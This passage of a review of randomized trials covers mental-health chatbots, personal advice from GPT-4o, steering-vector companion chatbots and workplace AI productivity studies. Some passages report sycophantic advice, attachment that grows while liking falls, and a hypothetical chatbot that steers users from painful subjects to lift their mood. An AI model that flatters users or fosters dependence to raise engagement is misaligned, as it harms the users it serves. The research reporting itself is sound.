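The same design produced gains in two smaller trials. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) gives the Therabot results alongside those of a later trial. The other small trial, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone.

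| App | Participants | Length | Estimate against a waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf | 1,964 women in distress | 6 months | Mental health 0.29 SD better |
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinical symptoms or at high risk of an eating disorder | 4 weeks of use, 8 weeks in all | Depression score fell 3.5 points further at 4 weeks and 3.7 at 8 weeks |
| Flourish | 486 undergraduates | 6 weeks | Positive feelings 0.33 SD higher; no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress |

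Therabot's users improved by 7.9 points over eight weeks, but people on the waiting list improved by 4.2 points without the chatbot. People tend to join such trials when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. A company that tracked only its own users would have credited Therabot with about twice the benefit that the trial found.

The Flourish result is weaker than the other two. Students with the app also reported less loneliness and more resilience, among other gains, but the p-values for these trends were between 0.02 and 0.05. The researchers measured about a dozen outcomes, and none of the trends would remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many. Two authors are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares. The students came from two universities and a community college, and most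 had no clinical symptoms, which may explain why depression and anxiety did not change.

### What the waiting list leaves in

When people given an app do better than people on a waiting list, the difference includes the effects of having something new to do, feeling looked after and expecting to improve. People with the app may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, although Angelucci and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations for their results. They point out that 58% of users who described the app in their own words mentioned better well-being, but users can't tell whether the improvement came from the app's content or from the attention.

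An active control removes some of these influences from the estimate. Suppose that depression scores fall by the following amounts over eight weeks (the numbers are invented):

| What people get | Average fall in score | Advantage of the therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | 3 | 3 |
| A chatbot for talking about hobbies | 5 | 1 |
| A therapy chatbot | 6 | – |

The therapy chatbot group did three points better than the waiting-list group and one point better than the hobby chatbot group. A woman who would otherwise get no help can expect to be three points better off with the therapy chatbot, but a clinic that wants to know whether the therapeutic content matters should look at the one-point difference.

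The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference δ between two groups whose scores have a standard deviation σ, each group needs this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

If σ is six points, a trial needs 63 people per group to detect a three-point advantage and about 565, nine times as many, to detect a one-point advantage. A trial with an active control and a few hundred participants may therefore fail to detect a benefit even when the app works as its makers claim.

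### A year with a chatbot or a book club

The trial that Gallagher reports compared a chatbot with an active control and found no benefit. Norell and colleagues enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, a chatbot for health questions. The other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month and offered optional contact with the study's staff.

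After 12 months, depression scores were 0.23 points better with Rosie on a 27-point scale (interval from 1.05 points better to 0.59 worse). Anxiety scores were 0.10 points worse with Rosie on a 21-point scale (0.77 better to 0.96 worse). The groups did not differ detectably in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep either.

Gallagher notes that the Rosie and Therabot trials differed in population and length as well as comparator. The population matters because the median depression score at the start of the Rosie trial was 3, so at least half its participants could not have improved by the 3.5 points that separated Therabot from its waiting list. Rosie also wasn't designed as therapy. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, an earlier pilot study with 29 people, describes it as answering questions about pregnancy, parenting and child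 development.

*Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) describes another trial with new mothers. The 184 women had all screened positive for symptoms, and got either Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that follows scripts, or a place on a waiting list. Those with Woebot improved far more over six weeks. This trial differed from the Rosie trial in the product, the women's symptoms and the comparator, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference in results.

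The Rosie trial comes closer to showing that the chatbot is harmless than that it helps. If worsening by less than one point on each scale is considered harmless, both average results would count as harmless. But the estimates for serious symptoms are much less precise. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common with Rosie, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.36, so Rosie could substantially raise or lower the rate. Participants who were pregnant when they enrolled reported 40% more complications with Rosie. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have made them more aware of symptoms, or that the result may be due to chance.

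Comparing a chatbot with human help is a more demanding test. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial that assigned distressed university students to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. At the end, students assigned to the AI had lower anxiety than those in group therapy. Including both comparison groups in one trial is a better way to learn what each contributes than comparing separate trials. The result does not show that the AI would match individual therapy, in which the student has the therapist's full attention.

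### Advice that people follow

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

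By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed its advice. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, but this comparison is not randomized because they chose what to discuss.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being, in units close to standard deviations, than people who had talked about hobbies (interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Any average harm from personal advice at that point, compared with a chat about hobbies, was therefore below a margin of 0.10 SD, and any average benefit was no more than 0.04.

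Every participant talked to GPT-4o, so the trial only compares two kinds of conversation and can't show whether either was better than none. That would require a group without AI, as in trials that ask people to abstain from ChatGPT. The paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

Luettgau and colleagues also chose an outcome that is hard to change, overall well-being. A man who takes a chatbot's advice to apply for a better job may feel no better overall three weeks later, even if the advice was excellent. Asking whether the particular problem had improved would have been a more sensitive measure. The researchers did ask whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, and the answers were no more favorable for personal problems than for hobbies.

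People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but those who followed advice about hobbies gained at least as much. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may have been about to feel better anyway, so the larger gains don't prove that good advice works.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Giving it personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and improved well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08) compared with a chatbot without those details. But the personalized version did no better than the conversation about hobbies.

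A filter checked each reply before participants saw it and replaced potentially harmful ones. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial therefore can't show that an unfiltered chatbot is harmless, especially for people in crisis, whom it did not study.

### Making the chatbot friendlier

Studying the effects of a chatbot companion takes more than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomized how much relationship-building behavior the chatbot showed, such as joking, expressing emotion or claiming experiences of its own.

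To control this precisely, the researchers changed the calculations inside an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to its internal state:

new state = original state + λ × steering vector

The model behaves normally at λ = 0, is warm and personal at λ = 1, and is cold and formal at λ = −1. The trial used five values, as a drug trial uses several doses. Users find it harder to override a steering vector than a written instruction.

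The main comparison was between people whose chatbots were relationship-seeking (positive λ) and those whose chatbots had a negative λ. Relationship-seeking chatbots left people in a better mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale (interval 1.4 to 3.7). After the month, emotional health was the same in both groups (difference 0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combines loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD better with the relationship-seeking chatbots, but the interval included zero (−0.02 to 0.10).

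People rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of the friendlier chatbots also reported an average of six points more sadness at the end of each week's conversations, and a stronger intention to seek AI company in future. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, around λ = 0.5. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like one with a λ of about 0.3.

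Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people can come to want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, which is below the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, given that about 68% came to want the chatbot more and 41% came to like it less. Better evidence comes from comparing the randomized groups, where about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at a parting need not be a sign of dependence.

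The researchers also assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. After a month, those who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 SD, interval 0.01 to 0.11). A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with that group, people who discussed politics for a month improved, while those who discussed their emotions stayed about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something better. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

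In both British trials, people who discussed personal matters with a general chatbot did no better than people who talked about something else. Neither result shows whether a lonely person is better off talking to a warm chatbot than spending the evening alone.

### Memory, flattery and the amount of use

Companies increasingly let chatbots remember their users, which might deepen any attachment users form. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind analyzed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user drawn from a survey, and the control group's had neither.

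People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed. Personalization made almost no difference. The effects were 0.03 SD for memory and 0.08 SD for the profile, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The researchers did not measure well-being, so the trial is evidence about attachment and advice, not about whether users benefited.

Such trials must match their groups carefully. In the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, even though the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The personalized chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may explain the difference.

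After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. The group with survey profiles did not show this decline, and was about 0.3 SD more comfortable asking experts than the control group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a survey seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend. Every group used a chatbot, so the decline might have causes other than chatbot use, such as answering the same questions twice.

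Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice left people less satisfied with their interactions with others. The trial extends experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who measured people's intentions after a single conversation. It also suggests that trials that measure only mood could miss harm to users' relationships.

How much people use a chatbot is harder to randomize. In the MIT Media Lab's joint trial with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomized whether participants typed or spoke and what kinds of things they discussed, but participants chose how long to spend. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT at the end, which is the correlation mentioned earlier.

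Angelucci and colleagues did vary use at random. After three months, they let a randomly chosen half of the women with Mindsurf keep full access for another three. These women used the app for 68 minutes more than the others, a 39% increase, but their mental health was no better. The extension tested light use late in the trial, when most women had already stopped opening the app, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

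### Momentary mood and lasting well-being

The Mindsurf trial found a lasting benefit from very little use, while the trial by Kirk and colleagues found a better mood after each session and no lasting benefit from a month of them. A rough model helps to explain how both can happen:

change in average well-being = m × s + h − d

Here *m* is the lift in mood around a session and *s* is the share of waking time that the lift lasts. In the rest of the person's life, *h* is the gain from anything they do differently because of the chatbot, such as sleeping better or settling a quarrel, and *d* is the loss from whatever the chatbot replaces, such as an evening with friends.

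If the 2.5-point lift in mood from a friendlier chatbot lasts for one of the day's 16 waking hours, it raises the day's average mood by 2.5 / 16, or about 0.16 points out of 100. Even if the lift never faded, a slight change in sleep or friendships would outweigh it. A questionnaire about the past two weeks would hardly detect it.

In the Mindsurf trial, *m* × *s* can't explain the benefit, so if the gain is real, it must come almost entirely from *h*. The women used the app for an average of 242 minutes in six months, or about four of their 2,900 waking hours. By the end, fewer than 10% still used it in a given week, but mental health was still 0.25 SD better.

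The women reported more of the habits the app recommends, such as breathing exercises and a regular bedtime. Angelucci and colleagues estimate that better sleep and healthier behavior account for 34% to 48% of the gain. That estimate is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomized access to the app, not sleep. People who feel less depressed also sleep better, so the gain may have caused some of the improvement in sleep.

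Measuring mood right after a session can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. People who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o felt worse immediately afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Someone who finally faces a debt may feel bad that evening but be better off over the following year. A chatbot trained to maximize users' mood at the end of each conversation might learn to steer them away from such subjects.

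These results also make return visits harder to interpret, because a company that ranked Mindsurf and the relationship-seeking chatbots by retention would get the order wrong. Most of the women with Mindsurf stopped using it but kept their gains, although Zhu and colleagues argued that people can't benefit from a course of support after abandoning it. People with the relationship-seeking chatbots increasingly wanted more of them, but their health didn't improve.

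### Therapy apps and general assistants

A single average effect of "AI for well-being" across all these trials would not help anyone choose between real options. Weighting Mindsurf's 0.29 SD and GPT-4o's −0.02 SD by the number of participants gives about 0.12 SD, which describes neither product. The average also combines a comparison with waiting and a comparison with another chat.

The products work differently too. Mindsurf's chatbot discusses only mental health and directs users to exercises, and professionals review a sample of its conversations with names removed. A general assistant discusses whatever the user brings up and has no course of treatment to complete. In Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Heinz and colleagues distinguish Therabot from companion chatbots, which they say may be very engaging but have not been trained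 or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

The trials also recruited different kinds of people. The Mindsurf and Therabot trials recruited people who had symptoms and wanted help, so there was room for improvement. The two British trials recruited from the general population and assigned the subject of conversation. A general assistant might do more good, but also more harm, to someone who turns to it in distress than to a volunteer whom researchers ask to discuss a problem.

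"Special-purpose" is still too broad a category, since it includes both Rosie, which answers health questions, and Therabot, which treats depression. Even the Mindsurf trial doesn't isolate how much AI adds, because the control group had none of the app's features. The exercises might have worked nearly as well without the chatbot. Angelucci and colleagues note that the gains are similar to those in earlier studies of digital self-help tools. A trial could measure the chatbot's effect by giving one group the whole app and another the same app without the chatbot.

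A health service doesn't need that answer before offering the app, because it would buy the whole package. Institutions pay about $1 per user per month for Mindsurf. Angelucci and colleagues value the reduction in missed work at $35 per woman over six months, compared with a cost of $6. They also calculate a benefit about 400 times the cost, but nearly all of that comes from valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000. At this price, the app would be worth offering to similar women even if the true effect were half as large.

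There is much less evidence that general assistants help, although more people rely on them. A third of the British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

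## Workplace trials of speed, output, skill and earnings

People who open a support app usually do so for their own sake. Employees often use AI because their employer bought it, and the benefit may go to the employer, the employee or the customer. Suppose AI cuts a job from five hours to four. Who gains first depends on the pay arrangement:

| Pay arrangement | What changes for the worker | Who gains first |
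|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary and fixed hours | Same pay, 25% more work done | Employer |
| Fixed salary, free to leave when the job is done | Same pay, one hour off | Worker |
| $200 for the job | Earns $50 an hour instead of $40 | Worker |
| $40 an hour | Earns $160 for the job instead of $200 | Customer |

A trial that measured only time would report the same 20% saving in all four cases.

### More code from software developers

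Software companies have run some of the largest workplace trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an AI assistant that suggests completions for the code they are typing. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and therefore a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Results also varied between the companies, so the combined figure is a rough guide for other employers.

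Less experienced developers used the assistant more often and gained more from it. This would benefit them if their employers rewarded the extra work, but the outcome measured was the number of completed tasks, which is much closer to what employers want than to what developers want. Even for employers, the number is an imperfect measure because tasks differ in size and value.

Giving everyone the same task avoids that problem. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 Google engineers and found that AI significantly shortened the time they spent on the task. They described this as a lab study and warned that a result from Google's internal tools in summer 2024 might not hold for other tools or later years.

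Productivity gains tend to be smaller in more realistic settings. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Novices tended to gain most on these tasks, but some may have submitted the AI's output unchanged, which the reviewers call "passive pasting".

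### Less email, the same meetings

Most office work is harder to count than code, so Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, measured how people spent their working time. In a six-month experiment, they gave a random half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into email, documents and meetings.

Workers offered the tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Regular users, who used it in more than half of the weeks, saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. A complier calculation divides the effect of the offer by the share of workers who became regular users because of it. The two figures fit this calculation if that share was about 36%, since 1.3 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6. If occasional users also saved time, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high.

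Regular users also finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues attribute this difference to coordination, since a worker can answer email faster without anyone else's agreement but can't shorten a meeting alone. Only some workers had the tool, so a trial of this kind may miss changes that a whole team would make together.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft's earlier report on the experiment, found a smaller saving of half an hour a week, but it only counted time spent reading email. It also found that nearly 40% of workers with access used the tool regularly. Many employers would therefore be paying for licences that most of their staff do not use regularly.

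An hour saved on email benefits workers if they use it to go home earlier or do more interesting work. If a manager fills that hour with more email, the employer may still gain.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Developers' own impressions of AI can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they regularly worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

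The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%).

Developers listed the tasks before the draw, so they couldn't choose easier ones after learning that they had to work without AI. But they still chose which tasks to list. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he left out work that felt too important or daunting to risk doing by hand. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more.

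The trial tested early-2025 tools on developers who already knew their projects well. It provided good evidence that those developers were slower with the tools on the tasks they submitted, but little evidence about novices on unfamiliar projects. The tools have since changed a great deal.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took part along with 47 new ones, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the results:

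| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither confidence interval rules out a slowdown. The selection of participants and tasks was a bigger problem. More developers than before refused to do half their tasks without AI, even though METR offered $50 an hour for work on projects they chose themselves. Those most convinced of AI's value were the most likely to stay out of the trial. The lower pay, down from $150 an hour in the first trial, probably also deterred some people.

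Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to 20 minutes each. Doing all ten takes 400 minutes with AI and 600 without, a saving of 33%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that suit AI out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 11% (320 minutes against 360), even if the remaining tasks are assigned fairly at random.

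Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI came out too short and AI looked worse than it was. Developers who used AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, often did unrelated work while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

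METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor AI, it raised the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20%, which is still far below the gains many developers report.

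The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of the effect of today's AI. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points remains more useful, because it gives a reason to doubt other self-reports. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

### Doing more and doing what matters

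Even an accurate estimate of time saved can exaggerate what AI adds, because people take on different work once AI makes that work quicker. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours of a day on work that AI doesn't affect, and one hour using AI to build a dashboard that would take ten hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 17 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 2.1 times. But the researcher wouldn't have spent ten hours on the dashboard. If it is worth as much as an hour and a half of the researcher's other work, the day's output is worth 8.5 hours of that work instead of eight, a gain of 6%.

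In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to underestimate their gains.

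Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It found public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample also represents technical workers poorly, because only about 2% of those METR emailed replied.

Studying records of AI use is cheaper than running a trial and doesn't rely on memory. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts would have taken by hand. The transcripts came from seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but METR treats these as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The transcripts cover only work that people gave to AI, and much of it may have been work like the dashboard.

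METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. It randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which gives a language model further training. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making them 1.8 times as fast.

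Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But like a company's A/B test, the pilot can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used a single task with a clear measure of success, and AI is especially well suited to work on programs that can be timed automatically.

METR has also studied a whole company without running a trial. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. These figures measure the company's gain and don't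 show whether its researchers work shorter or longer days.

### Business owners who gained and business owners who lost

Small-business owners keep their profits, so a trial with owners can directly measure the benefit to the user. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They randomly gave some of them an AI business adviser that used GPT-4, and compared revenues and profits. The participants ran businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and those with the adviser consulted it over WhatsApp.

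Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well did just over 15% better with the AI adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, those effects would average to a gain of about 3.5%, which is hard to detect because small businesses' revenue varies so much.

*Does ChatGPT Really Help Small Businesses?* reports that the researchers first thought some businesses got poor results because they asked the AI about much harder problems. If that were right, a developer could help by warning users away from questions the model handles badly.

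A later version of the paper rejects this explanation. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Suppose the AI suggests cutting prices, advertising more and dropping a product that doesn't sell, each of which is reasonable for some businesses. An owner with thin margins who cuts prices may lose money, while a more experienced owner sees that risk and drops the product instead.

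The second explanation fits the data better, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in results, because Otis and colleagues randomized access to the adviser, not how people used it. Owners of stronger businesses may also have had more cash to act on good advice, regardless of their judgment. If the second explanation is right, no offline test of the AI's answers could have predicted the losses, since both groups received much the same answers.

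The less experienced developers in the trials by Cui and colleagues gained most, whereas the weaker businesses in Kenya lost. One possible reason is that developers get feedback sooner. A developer can run a suggested line of code and find out within seconds that it fails, while a shopkeeper who cuts prices may not find out for weeks that it was a mistake, and will have lost money by then.

### Better drafts, but not always better lawyers

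Workers also care about what they will be able to do later. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) measured both the quality of work done with AI and workers' skill without it. They followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Lawyers in the AI group received a patent-drafting tool and training in how to use it. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had the tool.

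In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that drafts were 0.34 SD better with AI after ten days and 0.38 SD better after 90 days. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved their drafts most, which narrowed the gap in draft quality between them and senior lawyers.

After 90 days, everyone also reviewed and corrected a draft without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that senior lawyers who had worked with the tool did 0.45 SD better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, but their scores were more spread out.

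Experienced lawyers may learn from an AI draft because they can see what is wrong with it. Three months of checking such drafts is also good practice for a test of that skill. A junior who can't yet spot the faults may accept the draft and learn little. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of an "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). A junior's supervisors could also overestimate the junior's competence, since they mainly see the improved drafts.

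The result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 of them took the unassisted test, including seven in the control group. With groups of that size, the confidence interval typically extends almost 0.9 SD on either side of the estimate, so the trial might have missed even a large effect of the tool on juniors' skills, whether good or bad. Attrition may also have biased the comparison, since only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and several of the researchers work there.

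A trial by Shen and Tamkin gives clearer evidence of a loss, though over a much shorter period. They had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code) and randomly let some use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI then scored 0.74 SD lower on a test taken without it. The size of the loss is uncertain because the sample was small, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. AI didn't significantly shorten the task. Developers who delegated the work to AI scored lowest, as in the education trials, but they chose to delegate, so delegating may not have caused their lower scores.

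Such a loss matters only if the worker will need the skill. A developer who uses the library once, with AI always at hand, may lose nothing by not learning it, but one who has to find a fault in the AI's code needs to understand that code. In interviews for *From Junior to Senior* (2026), junior developers said that AI made them faster but that they felt less ownership of their work. One said "I have no idea why it works" about code that carried his name.

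### Is more output better for the worker?

Inferring that a worker is better off because output rose assumes that the worker gets a share of the gain and that nothing else about the job gets worse. The first assumption is safe for the Kenyan owners, because they keep the profits. The trials provide little support for either assumption in the case of salaried employees, because the main results concern output, time and skill rather than pay, stress or satisfaction.

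Pay is hard to study in these trials. Employers often review salaries only once a year, and the Copilot trial lasted six months. The control group also works for the same firm, so if AI made the firm more profitable and it raised everyone's pay by 3%, the trial would show no effect on pay.

A trial among current employees also leaves out people whom the firm never hires. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll records that workers aged 22 to 25 had seen a 16% relative decline in employment in occupations exposed to AI, and that firms had adjusted mainly through the number of jobs rather than pay. This evidence doesn't come from a trial, and Danish data show almost no effect. But AI could raise the output of every junior in a workplace trial while making it harder for the next junior to get a job.

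Satisfaction is easier to measure. The plan for the patent trial, which Autor (2025) registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, listed lawyers' satisfaction with drafting as a main outcome, alongside quality and time. Lawyers would report their own satisfaction and time. Self-reports are reasonable for satisfaction, since nobody else knows how the work feels, but METR's first trial gives reason to distrust workers' own reports of time.

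The same trial also shows that developers can be satisfied with AI even when it doesn't make them faster. If AI makes a task less tiring, a developer might sensibly prefer to use it even when the task takes longer, though the employer would lose time. Some of the developers who refused to work without AI may have refused for this reason, although many clearly expected to be faster as well. One compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

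METR surveyed workers to estimate how much money their AI tools are worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because answers varied widely and some exceeded the person's whole salary, which METR had estimated using a language model. METR also notes that the question can't measure the tools' full value, because most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers the same question, and giving workers' answers real consequences by taking away some people's AI for a month.

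## Experiments that take AI away from its users

METR struggled to find developers who would do even half their tasks without AI. Researchers who study AI in everyday life have a milder form of the same problem. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 56% of American adults used generative AI in late 2025. Most of the rest have had years to try a chatbot and haven't taken it up, so a trial that gives them one shows little about the people who already use it every day.

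AI may also affect established users differently from beginners. Someone who has just started using ChatGPT may still ask a colleague for help when a spreadsheet breaks, but after two years they may no longer think to ask. Trials that assign people a few weeks of chatbot use, such as the one the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), may end before such habits change.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a random group of a product's existing users to stop using it for a time, and compare them with users who continue. If those who stop do better, that is evidence that the product was making them worse off. Dora Zhao, who led such an experiment at Stanford, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that her team chose this design because AI assistants were already common when planning began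 and "we wanted to understand the effects of sustained usage".

### Four weeks without Facebook

Economists had already used the method on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time both socializing with family and friends and watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose. They became less politically polarized but also knew less about the news, so a researcher who measured only news knowledge would have concluded that Facebook was good for its users.

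After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the control group and put a lower money value on it.

Two larger trials followed before the 2020 election. In each trial, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked one group to stop using the platform for six weeks and a control group to stop for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD without Facebook and 0.041 SD without Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested (Reason, 2025).

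### Two weeks without an AI assistant

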